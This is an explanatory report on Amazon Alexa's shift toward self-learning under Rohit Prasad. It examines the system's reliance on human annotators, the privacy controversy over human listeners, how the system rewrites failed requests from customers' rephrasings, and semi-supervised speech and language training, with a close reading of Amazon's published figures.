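# Rohit Prasad on Alexa's self-learning and the reduction of human annotation

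## What Prasad proposed and how Alexa depended on human labels

Amazon released its voice assistant, Alexa, in November 2014 inside the Echo, a speaker that answers spoken requests for things such as music, weather and timers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2019 episode *Rohit Prasad*, Prasad said that he joined in April 2013, when the speech recognition team had six people. He was Alexa's head scientist until 2023, when he took over Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, Amazon announced that he would leave at the end of that year.

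Between 2018 and 2021, Prasad argued in talks and articles that Alexa should learn from its users and rely less on hand-labeled data. Amazon calls this self-learning.

### One request and the people behind it

When a customer says, "Alexa, what's the weather in Austin?", software on the Echo detects the wake word, "Alexa", and begins streaming audio to Amazon's servers. There, speech recognition (ASR) turns the audio into words, and language understanding (NLU) turns the words into a structured request. The request has a domain (here, weather), an intent (the action the customer wants, here a forecast) and slots (the details the action needs, here a city). Other software matches names to real things, such as "the Stones" to the Rolling Stones rather than Stone Temple Pilots. Speech synthesis then reads the answer aloud.

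A mistake early in this chain carries through to the end. If speech recognition mishears another city's name as "Boston", language understanding will produce a well-formed request for the wrong city. Nothing in the text will look odd, so somebody has to listen to the recording to find the error.

Alexa's models were trained mostly through supervised learning, which uses examples that human annotators have labeled with the correct answer. For speech recognition, that answer is a transcript of the recording, and for language understanding, it is a set of labels showing what the customer meant. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), reprinting a Bloomberg investigation, described a worker in Boston who searched recordings for "Taylor Swift" and marked that the customer meant the musician. Amazon gives the example of a British customer who asks when the Spurs play and means the London soccer team,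 not the basketball team in San Antonio.

Alexa relied on such examples from the start. Prasad told Fridman that many language systems of the time used hand-written grammar rules, while his team trained statistical models first and added exact-match rules afterwards to fix the models' bugs. Before the launch, the team had no customers to record, so it had to collect its own recordings of people talking across a room. He said that with this data and deep learning, error rates fell by a factor of five within six months.

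Human annotation doesn't keep pace with the product's growth. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reviewers worked nine hours a day and each got through as many as 1,000 clips in that time, or about one every 32 seconds. By November 2019 Alexa was handling billions of interactions a week in 15 language variants. At that top speed, a thousand annotators working five days a week would review five million clips a week, or 0.5 percent of one billion interactions. Labels also take time to have any effect, because engineers must collect them, retrain a model and release it. Prasad later said this took weeks for the kind of error he cared about.

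### Prasad's case from 2018 to 2021

Prasad presented self-learning as the last of five areas of Alexa research at an Amazon product event in Seattle on September 20, 2018. Amazon's article about the talk contrasts it with supervised training on data "laboriously annotated by hand", but does not attribute that phrase to Prasad. It quotes him as saying, "we want Alexa to learn at a much faster pace." His example was a customer near Seattle who asks unsuccessfully for the satellite radio station Sirius XM Chill, then tries "Sirius channel 53" instead. Software could detect that the second request had worked and treat both names as the same station. The technique was still months from release.

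In the same talk he reported that active learning, in which software picks the most useful training examples, could cut the data needed to train a system by up to 97 percent. Unlike self-learning, active learning still needs annotators to label examples, but far fewer of them.

By November 2019 the plan had become a working system. Prasad spoke at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon and published a written version the next day, Amazon Science's *Alexa at five* (2019). He stated his aim as "reducing reliance on supervised learning". As evidence, he cited a speech recognizer trained largely on unlabeled audio and a system that corrected failing requests "without any human annotator in the loop". He wrote that Alexa was each week correcting millions of defects, or exchanges that leave the customer dissatisfied, with some help from customers' answers to questions such as "did you mean…?" Yet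 the same article credits Alexa's large gains in accuracy since 2014 partly to methods that still need annotators, namely active learning and semi-supervised learning, which trains on a small labeled set together with a much larger unlabeled one.

Fridman complained to Prasad that Alexa kept playing a cover of "Stairway to Heaven" instead of the Led Zeppelin recording, and that he had to correct it the same way every time. Prasad first offered a manual fix, saying "feel free to send it to me, we'll take care of it". He then made his strongest claim about self-learning, describing it as "fully unsupervised", with "no human in the loop and no labeling happening". Fridman's complaint doesn't refute that claim, because the system looked for patterns across many customers, and a problem peculiar to one household may not have recurred often enough for the system to correct it. But millions of automatic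 corrections can still leave many errors uncorrected.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Prasad also made a qualification that is missing from his prepared statements. He said the next wave of research would use less labeled data, but he did not mean that machines would have less data to learn from. He wanted them to learn faster from the large amount of data they already had.

At Amazon's device event in September 2020, Prasad shifted the emphasis to customers teaching Alexa. His published remarks (Amazon, 2020) don't mention labels or annotators. He introduced a feature that lets Alexa ask what an unfamiliar phrase means. His example was "Rohit's reading mode", which to him meant a light at 40 percent brightness. Alexa would store the definition only for that customer's account, so it would help one household, unlike the Sirius fix, which helps everyone who asks for the station.

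Prasad's 2021 Amazon Science article, *Alexa: The science must go on*, made "self-learning and data efficient" one of four aims for Alexa, alongside being conversational, proactive and trustworthy. Alexa should improve "without requiring manually labeled data", he wrote, and should "strive to learn directly from customers". He reported that the correction system was addressing 15 percent of defects, some within hours of detection, where supervised learning would have taken weeks. A few paragraphs later, he set a weaker goal for new abilities, which should need "as little manually labeled data as possible".

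Prasad tends to combine the claims that Alexa needs fewer labels, corrects errors faster, and learns directly from customers, but one can be true without the others. Active learning can reduce the need for labels without using customers' behavior. Alexa could correct errors faster even if Amazon employed as many annotators as before, since software may be fixing errors that no annotator would have reached. The 15 percent figure concerns this second claim, because it measures defects, not how many labels Amazon stopped buying. The third claim is about where the information comes from, and Amazon could learn from customers' complaints and still pay people to label them.

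Customers supply that information in two ways. Implicit feedback is behavior that suggests a failure but isn't meant to teach Alexa anything, such as interrupting it or rephrasing a request. Explicit feedback is given deliberately, as a correction, an answer to Alexa's question, or a definition. Amazon's scientists have not always used these terms the same way. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2019) counts an interruption as explicit feedback and an abandoned session as implicit. Prasad called interruptions implicit in 2021, and this report follows his usage.

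Prasad still praised the annotators. On a page about Alexa Data Services, the team that does the labeling, Amazon quotes him as saying that many of Alexa's scientific breakthroughs "wouldn't be possible without their hard work". The page is also a recruitment notice, so some warmth is to be expected, but the praise is consistent with how the systems were built. The correction system works on top of models that annotators helped to train, and even the recognizer that learned from unlabeled audio began with a teacher model trained on hand-labeled speech.

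### The people who listened

Most customers learned about this work in April 2019, between Prasad's Seattle and Lisbon talks, when Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to recordings from Echo owners' homes and offices. The investigation, which also appeared as Bloomberg Law's *Is Anyone Listening to You on Alexa?* (2019), drew on accounts from seven people who had worked on the program. The teams included employees and contractors in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania.

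Much of what the reviewers heard was dull, but they also had to transcribe recordings that the Echo had made by accident. One worker said each reviewer transcribed as many as 100 of these a day. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Staff shared clips in internal chat rooms to get help deciphering a word or because they found a clip funny.

Amazon replied that it annotated "an extremely small sample" of recordings and that reviewers had no direct access to information identifying the person or account. But a screenshot that Bloomberg saw showed an account number, the customer's first name and the device's serial number. Amazon's claim about the sample size is more plausible because, as the arithmetic above suggests, thousands of listeners could review only a tiny fraction of billions of weekly requests. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette noted that Amazon's marketing and privacy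 materials did not explicitly mention human listeners.

People in the industry were less surprised. Nico Acosta of Twilio, whose tools developers use to build Alexa apps, told Newcomb (2019) in *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I.* that all speech engines need real-world audio and a human to transcribe it. Richard Ford of the security firm Forcepoint agreed that such recordings were the best training data, though he pointed out that Amazon could pay volunteers for theirs.

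In August 2019 Amazon let customers opt out of human review of their recordings. Its statement, which VentureBeat published, said that using an existing privacy setting would now also keep a customer's recordings out of "supervised learning workflows" involving manual review. The company considered excluding everyone by default but decided against it. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, defended the decision in an interview with GeekWire (2019), calling human review "critically important to making Alexa better". Amazon thus still considered annotators essential in the year that Prasad celebrated a system with no annotator in the loop.

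### Does self-learning protect privacy?

Self-learning would have been a natural answer for Amazon to give to the scandal. Prasad's colleague Ruhi Sarikaya, the director of applied science for Alexa AI, argued in a conference keynote that self-learning needs no data annotation and therefore "scales better while protecting customer privacy" (*Why ambient computing needs self-learning*). Prasad mostly discussed self-learning and privacy separately. With Fridman he discussed privacy in terms of transparency and customer control, and in 2021 he treated it as part of trustworthiness, with its own research.

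Sarikaya's point has some merit. Software can work out that "Sirius XM Chill" fails and "Sirius channel 53" succeeds without anyone hearing a recording. Many customers would rather have a statistical model process their requests than have a stranger listen to them.

The model still needs detailed records. To learn from a rephrased request, it must have both requests, in order, from the same customer, along with some sign of which one worked. The label-generating model that Sarikaya describes takes in the customer's words, Alexa's reply, the exchanges before and after, and the raw audio. Another of his systems uses a customer's habitual requests to guess which town called Wilkerson they mean. Having fewer people listen improves privacy, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon holds less data.

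In a June 2019 letter to Senator Chris Coons, Amazon (2019) confirmed that it kept recordings and transcripts until the customer deleted them. Four years later, the Justice Department sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that until mid-2019 Amazon kept transcripts even after customers had deleted the matching recordings, and continued using them to improve its products. It also alleged that for about a year from August 2018, 30,000 employees could access customers' recordings, and that roughly half of them had no business need to. That is far more people than an annotation program requires, and replacing annotators with software would not by itself have ended any of these employees' access.

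Amazon denied breaking the law and settled. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* that a federal court had entered an order with a $25 million penalty. According to the FTC, the order bars Amazon from creating or improving any data product with voice data that customers have asked it to delete. This matters more for self-learning than a limit on human listening would, because it applies however Amazon does its training.

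The case doesn't show that self-learning requires keeping everything forever. A customer who rephrases a request usually does so within moments, so Amazon could keep the original request and the rephrased one and discard the rest. The government argued that Amazon did not need to keep children's recordings indefinitely to improve speech recognition. A system built on one customer's habits needs to keep data longer, but Amazon still chooses how long.

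Amazon ended one of the alternatives on March 28, 2025, Newsday reported. The setting, called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", processed speech on the device and kept the audio out of Amazon's cloud. Amazon explained that Alexa's new generative AI features depend on cloud processing. The setting worked on only three devices, in English in the United States, and under 0.03 percent of customers had it on. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings. Under the current terms in Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the company then deletes the audio after processing but keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation, partly to improve its services. The transcripts are more useful than the audio for a method that learns from the wording of consecutive requests.

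In the same document, Amazon confirms that people still review a very small sample of interactions for supervised learning. It explains why with the example of a customer who asks about the weather in Austin and gets the weather in Boston.

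## Rewriting failed requests from customers' rephrasings

The correction system that Prasad praised replaces a request that tends to fail with one that tends to work, without changing Alexa's speech recognition or language understanding models. Pragaash Ponnusamy, Ruhi Sarikaya and other Amazon scientists explained the design in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*. In one of their examples, a customer asks for the band Imagine Dragons and Alexa transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons". Some customers give up, but others repeat the request more clearly and get their music. The system uses these repetitions, collected across millions of customers, to find which wording should replace the failed one.

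### From logs to a lookup table

The researchers started with three months of de-identified logs. They put the requests from each customer's device in time order and split them into sessions wherever more than 45 seconds passed between consecutive requests. Ideally, each session holds one customer's attempts to get one thing done.

People word the same request in many ways, so few sessions would match word for word. The team therefore replaced each utterance with the interpretation Alexa's language understanding had given it. "Play Despicable Me" becomes the music domain, the play-music intent and an album name, and "put on Despicable Me" can produce the same result. The team then counted how often each interpretation directly followed another, which gave them the probability of every possible next step.

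Every session also gets an artificial last step, to either success or failure. These end states are called absorbing because no path leads out of them, and the network is an absorbing Markov chain, in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current state. A session ends in failure if the customer's last words were an interruption such as "stop", or if Alexa last replied that it couldn't handle the request.

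Any session in which the software detects no failure counts as a success. A customer who gets the wrong song and doesn't bother to complain therefore counts as satisfied. In Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*, Sarikaya mentioned a more positive sign, a song that plays for a substantial time, but a resigned customer may also let the wrong song play.

To find the best replacement, the researchers put the probabilities of moving between interpretations into a matrix, Q. Multiplying Q by itself gives the probabilities of moving in exactly two steps, Q³ does the same for three, and so on. Adding these up for every number of steps gives

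N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The entry N(s,t) is the average number of times that a customer who starts at interpretation s will pass through t. The score for replacing s with t is then

score(s → t) = P(success | t) × N(s,t)

This is the probability that a customer who starts with s ends the session successfully, with t as the final request. The system picks the t with the highest score, as long as that score is higher than the probability that s succeeds immediately. If the best t is s itself, Alexa doesn't rewrite the request.

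In the team's worked example, customers in three sessions want the album *Despicable Me*. Alexa hears "stickable me" and produces three wrong interpretations, h0, h1 and h3. The correct interpretation is h2. The table shows the probability of each next step.

| From | h0 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| h1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
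| h3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A customer at h0 has a 1/4 chance of landing there again on the next try, so the average number of visits to h0 is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Each visit leads to h1 or h3 with a combined probability of 1/2, and both always lead to h2, so N(h0,h2) is 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Since h2 always succeeds, the score is also 2/3, compared with 0 without a rewrite. Ignoring the repeats gives the same result, because a customer who leaves h0 is equally likely to go to h1, h3 or failure, and two of those three routes end with the right album. The team required data from many more customers before it trusted the probabilities.

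The system then turns interpretations back into words. Alexa can interpret one utterance in several ways, so the system weights each score by how often the original wording led to s and how often t came from the candidate wording.

With about a million interpretations, Q would have a trillion entries, making it impractical to invert. But about 97 percent of starting interpretations reached an end state in a few steps, typically five or fewer, so the team traced paths to a depth of five and solved a small matrix for each starting point.

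Amazon repeated the process daily and loaded the results into a lookup table. When speech recognition produces "play babe shark", Alexa finds it in the table and passes "play baby shark" to language understanding instead. The same method can fix a phrase that Alexa hears correctly but doesn't understand ("turn the volume to half" becomes "volume five") or a customer's mistake, such as asking for the radio station Island 90.5 instead of Island 98.5. Alexa doesn't ask the customer to confirm the change, because the researchers thought the question would itself be annoying. Nobody has to retrain a model, which helps explain how Prasad could report that errors were fixed within hours.

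### How well the rewrites worked

Before the launch, annotators checked 5,679 pairs of requests and rewrites. They judged 93.4 percent of the rewrites accurate, and about 12 improved the customer's experience for each one that made it worse. As a baseline, the team trained a neural network on failed requests and their successful rephrasings, which reached 55.2 percent accuracy on the same requests.

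That comparison favors the Markov chain because it included only requests that the Markov chain had selected for rewriting. The neural network can attempt any request, even one that few customers have ever made, and the researchers acknowledged that it has higher recall, meaning that it can rewrite a larger share of the requests that need fixing. The test shows that the Markov chain's rewrites are usually correct, but it doesn't measure how many failed requests the Markov chain misses.

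Amazon then ran an A/B test for more than two weeks, comparing rewritten requests with requests left unchanged. The rewrites cut the defect rate by over 30 percent. Three months after release, the team found that, among rewrites that had made a statistically significant difference, 11.8 helped for each one that hurt. By July 2022, Sarikaya put the ratio at 8.5 to 1, without explaining the change.

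Amazon used a machine learning model to identify defective exchanges in the A/B test, and a model of this kind to remove bad rewrites. If it was the same model, its mistakes would inflate the result, because the bad rewrites it missed would stay in use without being counted as defects. The annotators' check of the 5,679 pairs therefore matters as separate evidence, and it also strongly favored the system.

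### What 15 percent and "tens of millions" count

The 30 percent reduction applies to requests that the system rewrote. Prasad's 2021 figure of 15 percent is a share of all defects, including those the system had no rewrite for. If Alexa had 1,000 defects a day and 500 came from requests in the lookup table, cutting those 500 by 30 percent would remove 150 defects, or 15 percent of the total. The 500 is hypothetical because Amazon has not published the real number.

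Prasad's word in Amazon Science, "addressing", could also mean that the system only tried to fix that 15 percent of defects. Prem Natarajan, Alexa AI's vice president of natural understanding, wrote in Amazon Science's *Alexa enters the "age of self"* that it was "correcting" 15 percent. Even if it did correct them all, 85 percent of defects remained. According to Natarajan, one reason is that the system acts only when enough people run into the same flaw.

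Prasad's weekly totals are harder to interpret. The "millions" he cited in 2019 included corrections that drew on customers' answers as well as those from the Markov chain. SiliconANGLE's *At re:MARS, Amazon Alexa evolves from ambient to generalizable intelligence* (2022) reported that he raised the figure to tens of millions a week at Amazon's re:MARS conference in June 2022. In Amazon Science's *Alexa's head scientist on conversational exploration, ambient AI* (2022), he said the new figure covered both customers' errors and errors in Alexa's language understanding models.

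By mid-2022 Amazon was running two other rewriting methods beside the original system, so the increase doesn't show that the original became ten times better. One method uses BERT, a language model from Google, to find rephrasings within a conversation. Prasad reported in Amazon Science's *“Ambient intelligence” will accelerate advances in general AI* that looking at the whole conversation, instead of comparing requests in pairs, had improved the detection of rephrasings by 28 percent on one test dataset. The other method uses the context of a request to rewrite it while the customer waits. According to Sarikaya, it cut defects by 13 percent in A/B tests, and adding a layer based on the customer's own habits cut them by a further 4 percent.

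One of Sarikaya's figures is hard to reconcile with Prasad's. In July 2022, Sarikaya said that the Markov chain method had rewritten "tens of millions" of speech recognition outputs, apparently in total. But he had written in January 2020 that the system was correcting millions of requests every week, and even one million a week would have come to more than 100 million by July 2022. He may have been counting distinct rewrites, or only one type of error. The weekly totals show that Amazon used the system on a large scale, but without definitions they don't show how much Alexa improved. For example, twenty million corrections would be 1 percent of two billion requests.

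### When the crowd is wrong

The formula finds the request that customers most often end up succeeding with, but it doesn't check whether that request means the same thing as the original. A customer who can't get Imagine Dragons may give up and ask for pop music, and if the pop music plays, the session counts as a success. Usually this does little harm, because people who give up ask for many different things, while people who rephrase end up using similar words. The method fails when many people give up in the same way, as in Sarikaya's example of customers who can't get the song they want and settle for the same chart hit.

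The system also learned to rewrite "play carter five by lil wayne" as "play carter four by lil wayne". The researchers say the logs may have included a period when requests for the newer album usually failed, so customers asked for something similar. Once the newer album was available, the rewrite would take them to the wrong one.

Other rewrites were too generic. "Play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs", because customers had tried many different things after the first request failed, and the only request they had in common was a vague one. The researchers thought they could fix these errors with hand-written rules or a model that ranks the candidates. Changes of meaning like the Lil Wayne one are harder to catch, since a rewrite often has to change Alexa's interpretation to help.

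The lookup table rewrites a request the same way for everyone, so a rewrite that suits most people can give worse results to customers with unusual tastes. Natarajan's example was a customer who asks for "Wow" and means Kate Bush's 1978 song, not Post Malone's 2019 hit. In 2021 his team was still working on adapting the method to individual preferences, which Fridman would have needed to get his preferred "Stairway to Heaven".

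### The guardrail

To catch bad rewrites, Amazon added a guardrail that runs every four hours. In its basic form, it compares the defect rates of the rewritten and original requests and removes the rewrite if its rate is significantly higher. This should eventually correct the Lil Wayne error, because requests for *Carter V* start to succeed once the album is available.

The expanded 2021 version of *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* illustrates the test with "play walk hard by dewey cox", which the system shortened to "play walk hard". The original request produced defects in 6 of 8 cases and the rewrite in 8 of 24. The researchers concluded that the improvement was statistically significant at the 0.01 level. But they report a p-value of 0.98 for the hypothesis that the rewrite is worse, so the one-sided p-value for an improvement is about 0.02, which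 is above the 0.01 threshold. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.05.

The mistake doesn't affect this rewrite, since the guardrail removes only rewrites that look harmful, but it shows how little evidence the guardrail's decisions may be based on. To help with rare requests, the team added models that predict a rewrite's defect rate from features such as its domain, intent and named items. If "play the song a. b. c." works well, "play the a. b. c. song" probably will too, even if it has occurred only once. The predictions are rough, with the two models scoring 66 and 62 percent on a scale where 50 percent is guesswork and 100 percent is perfect.

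Annotators reviewed 152 rewrites that the models had selected for removal and agreed that 113 were bad, a precision of 74.3 percent. Recall was much lower. From another 921 annotated rewrites, the team estimated that 6.4 percent of distinct rewrites were bad and that the guardrail removed about 12.9 percent of those. At these rates, 640 of every 10,000 distinct rewrites would be bad, and the guardrail would remove about 83 of them, along with some 29 that were fine. The researchers noted that precision and recall would both be higher if they weighted rewrites by how often customers triggered them. That is plausible, because evidence about common rewrites accumulates quickly, but the guardrail would still leave most of the rare errors in place.

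### The labels that remained

Prasad's phrase "no labeling happening" is accurate for an individual correction, but the system used human annotation for more than training its underlying models. The team fine-tuned the defect detector, a BERT model, on a small set of exchanges labeled inside Amazon. The team also sent a sample of traffic to annotators every week to check that the rewrites were still working.

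This uses human labor differently than ordinary supervised learning does. One set of labels for the detector can support millions of corrections, and the weekly sample doesn't have to grow with the number of requests. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues wrote in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) that systems like Alexa had come to limit manual annotation to "auditing and quality control purposes". Amazon's papers on the rewriting system don't report how many labels it saved.

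### When rewrites distort the feedback

The 2022 paper also identified a flaw in the original design. Once the system starts rewriting requests, its own corrections affect the logs it learns from next.

Ponnusamy and colleagues give the example of "play theme", a common mishearing of a request for the Lorde song "Team". Customers rephrase, and the system learns to substitute "play team by lorde". The logs then show "play theme" as a successful request. If the next version of the model doesn't account for the rewrite, it will drop the correction. The request will then fail again until customers rephrase and the system relearns the correction, which it will later lose in the same way.

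Treating every rewrite as if the customer had said it creates the opposite problem. Suppose "play la da dee" works until a faulty rewrite changes it to "play lady". The resulting failures count against the original request, so the next model is even more likely to rewrite a request that never needed fixing.

The researchers' solution was to record the rewrite as a separate step and give it a weight based on how well it performs. They called the model "self-aware", by which they meant only that it can tell customers' requests from the system's rewrites. It uses three weights:

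- α, on the link from the original request to the rewrite, is usually the estimated probability that customers do better with the rewrite than without it.
- β = α^ρ, on the link from the rewrite to the customer's next request, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two are in spelling and sound. A close repeat suggests that the rewrite failed, so it lowers β.
- γ = 1 − αβ, on a link that skips the rewrite and connects the original directly to the next request.

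If α is 0.9 and the customer nearly repeats the rewrite, so that ρ is 1, then β is 0.9 and γ is 0.19, and the model mostly keeps the rewrite in the chain. If α is 0.2 instead, γ rises to 0.96, and the model mostly leaves the rewrite out.

Amazon tested the new model for nearly six weeks in six languages. Compared with the old rewriting system, it reduced defects by 25.78 percent in English, and the reductions across languages ranged from 22.73 percent in German to 31.22 percent in French. When the researchers repeatedly retrained both models on new feedback, the old one became less accurate while the new one improved.

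The decline is surprising because Amazon reported in 2021 that the original reduction of about 30 percent had lasted more than 15 months. Both findings can be true, since the 30 percent covers only requests that the system is currently rewriting and wouldn't reflect useful corrections that the system had stopped making.

The new model still relies on an automated estimate of whether customers are satisfied, and it handles rare or highly personal requests poorly because they provide little data. If a popular rewrite that has worked for a long time suddenly stops working, the model may need a comparable volume of negative feedback to outweigh the earlier positive feedback, and many customers could get the wrong result before then. The researchers suggested giving more weight to recent data, but left that for future work and relied on separate, more frequently updated safeguards.

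## Unlabeled speech, automatic labels and teaching by customers

Rewriting works around the mistakes of Alexa's models without changing them. Amazon also looked for ways to train the models with fewer human labels and to let customers explain phrases that no annotator could have labeled for them.

### A million hours of speech without transcripts

*Lessons from Building Acoustic Models with a Million Hours of Speech* (Parthasarathi and Strom, 2019) describes the experiment behind the speech recognizer that Prasad cited in Lisbon. Parthasarathi and Strom trained an acoustic model, the part of a recognizer that turns audio into speech sounds, on 7,000 hours of transcribed US English and one million hours without transcripts. It would take a person 500 years to listen to the million hours once, at eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

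The researchers used teacher-student training. They first trained a large "teacher" network with 78 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) on the 7,000 labeled hours. The teacher processes each recording both forward and backward, which improves accuracy but makes it too slow for live use, because it can't start until the customer has stopped talking. The researchers ran it on the unlabeled audio, where it estimated the probability of each of 3,183 groups of speech sounds for every 30 milliseconds of sound. They stored the 20 highest probabilities each time and trained a "student" network to reproduce them. The student has 24 million parameters and is fast enough for live requests.

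Probabilities carry more information than a single best guess. If the teacher gives one sound 55 percent and another 40 percent, the student's training target reflects the ambiguity in the audio. The researchers expected this to limit the damage from bad recordings, so they didn't filter any out.

The researchers used the human labels to train the teacher, and returned to them repeatedly while training the student to guard against the teacher's mistakes. In a trial with 100,000 hours of unlabeled speech, this increased the reduction in word errors from 8.8 to 10.8 percent. (Amazon Science's *New speech recognition experiments demonstrate how machine learning can scale* calls this a 23 percent improvement, which is the relative increase between the two figures.) The researchers also used only human labels in the last stage of training, which is especially sensitive to wrong labels.

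On a general test, the finished student model made 11.6 percent fewer word errors than a model of the same design trained only on the labeled hours. The reduction was 6.7 percent on the cleanest recordings and 22.2 percent when the device was in a difficult spot in the room. Errors fell slightly more for non-native speakers than for native speakers.

Both models had the same 7,000 hours of labeled speech, so the experiment shows that adding unlabeled speech made the recognizer more accurate. It doesn't show that Amazon could have reached the old accuracy with fewer transcripts. In *Realizing Petabyte Scale Acoustic Modeling*, Parthasarathi, Sivakrishnan and colleagues (2019) wrote that Alexa's recognizer still improved with more manual transcription, but that the amounts required were impractical. The teacher model therefore labeled speech that Amazon would not have paid people to transcribe.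 Prasad wrote in Amazon Science that the technology was in use for UK English by November 2019.

### When labels are plentiful

Unlabeled speech helps less when Amazon already has a lot of labeled speech. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Large-scale Teacher-Student Training for On-device Acoustic Models*, tried the method on a student model of only 8 million parameters, meant to run on the device. The table shows what percentage fewer word errors the student made than the same model trained on labeled speech alone. The paper reports its final results against a weaker baseline, so the last column gives them recalculated against the model trained on labeled speech alone.

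| Labeled hours | Unlabeled hours | Before the last training stage | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.3 | 9.2 |
| 52,000 | 1,000,000 | 7.1 | not reported |
| 50,000 | 100,000, with an intermediate model | 14.4 | 1.6 |

With 52,000 labeled hours, the first 540,000 unlabeled hours produced most of the gain, and the remaining 460,000 added about one percentage point. The researchers then had the teacher train a mid-sized "assistant", which trained the student. They concluded that this recovered the lost gains, citing the 14.4 percent. But the last training stage helped the labels-only model more, and the student's advantage over it shrank to under 2 percent. Without the assistant, the student finished slightly worse than the labels-only model. This trial used a tenth as much unlabeled speech, so a larger one might have produced better results.

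The same paper comes closest to testing whether unlabeled speech can replace labels. In another experiment, the team limited the total to 7,000 hours of speech and varied how much of it was labeled, starting from 100 hours. They found that as the total grew, they could match a fully supervised system with a smaller proportion of labeled speech.

Some students in that experiment also outperformed their teachers, which is odd for a model that learns by imitation. The researchers worked out when this can happen in a simplified case with two possible answers. Suppose the teacher is wrong on a share R of examples. The student disagrees with a share e of the teacher's wrong answers, and each disagreement corrects an error. It also disagrees with a share a of the right answers, and each of those creates one. The student is at least as accurate as the teacher if

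R × e ≥ (1 − R) × a, or e/a ≥ (1 − R)/R

If the teacher is wrong 10 percent of the time, the student must be at least nine times as likely to differ from a wrong answer as from a right one. The researchers suspect that a smaller network does this because it generalizes better than the teacher.

Alexa's scientists also worked with large labeled sets. In *Efficient Large Scale Semi-Supervised Learning for CTC Based Acoustic Models*, Swarup, Chakrabarty and colleagues used 75,000 hours of labeled speech and 1.2 million hours of unlabeled speech. Labeled speech made up about 6 percent of their data, compared with 0.7 percent in the 2019 experiment.

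### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning reduces the cost of labeling more directly, by sending annotators only the most useful examples, often ones the current model labels with low confidence. A few strangely worded requests for Taylor Swift might teach Alexa much more than another thousand clear ones.

Prasad's 2018 figure of up to 97 percent less data would mean that, at best, 3,000 well-chosen examples could replace 100,000. Amazon's account of the talk doesn't identify the task or the level of accuracy. A saving of that size wouldn't necessarily shrink the annotation teams, because Amazon was adding languages and features that needed their own labels.

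### Labels from customers' rephrasings

Language understanding needs labels for intents and slots, which a customer's second attempt can supply. Suppose Alexa misinterprets "we decided to listen to the weeknd's blinding lights", and the customer then succeeds with "play blinding lights by the weekend". The interpretation of the second request shows what the first one meant. *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations* (Falke, Boese and colleagues, 2020) describes MARUPA, a system that turns such pairs into training examples. Prasad highlighted the work in his 2021 Amazon Science article. According to Amazon (2020), the paper won the best-paper award in the industry track of COLING, a computational linguistics conference.

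MARUPA looks for two requests within 30 seconds of each other and applies three tests:

- A paraphrase detector judges whether the requests mean the same thing.
- A friction detector judges whether Alexa misunderstood the first request and understood the second.
- A label projector matches the words of the two requests by spelling and copies the slot labels across. It rejects pairs that match poorly.

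The system keeps an example only if it occurs at least ten times and gets the same labels in at least 80 percent of cases. Engineers then retrain the language understanding model with the new examples added.

The paraphrase test matters because customers often move on to something else instead of rephrasing. For *Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language Understanding by Optimizing Diversity* (2019), annotators checked 9,100 pairs of requests and judged only about a third to be paraphrases. Falke's team trained its paraphrase detector without new annotation by generating 300,000 pairs from requests that Amazon had already labeled. The friction detector, however, needed some hand-labeled examples. In German, it found 60 percent of the friction cases, and 76 percent of the cases it flagged were real.

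In German, 70,000 new examples reduced the overall error rate by only 0.01 percent in relative terms. Errors fell by 2.9 percent on requests that occurred two or three times in the test data but rose by 0.5 percent on those that occurred only once. In Italian the overall rate rose slightly. In Hindi, where the system had found only 2,000 examples, errors increased in every group of rare requests. Falke and colleagues attributed this to Hindi's smaller user base and less mature models.

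They also tested the retrained models on automatically labeled examples that they had held back, and errors fell by 73 to 91 percent. That test favors MARUPA, because MARUPA supplied the correct answers and had selected requests that the old model got wrong. But the researchers rightly note that many of these requests are too rare to appear in the main test set, so an ordinary test may miss some of the benefit.

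Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, went further by labeling failures that no customer had rephrased. They trained one model to identify failures that better language understanding could plausibly fix. They trained another on more than eight million pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings to choose a better interpretation from those Alexa had already considered. Together these models labeled over 300,000 failed requests, which the team used to train a final step that reorders Alexa's candidate interpretations.

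The new step fixed requests such as "What's the weather at Mission Beach today?" Alexa had treated this as a general knowledge question and replied that there were no missions near Long Beach, California. The new version sent it to the weather service. But when a customer asked whether the Collard Festival was happening that day, the new version sent the question to the customer's calendar.

Annotators checked 1,000 of the automatic labels. They preferred the new interpretation in 399 cases and the old one in 77, and mostly saw no difference in the rest. They then reviewed 2,000 requests that the old and new systems had interpreted differently. The new system did better on 367 and worse on 196, and most of the others were ties. That is about 1.9 improvements for each new mistake, compared with about 12 in the pre-launch check of Alexa's rewrites.

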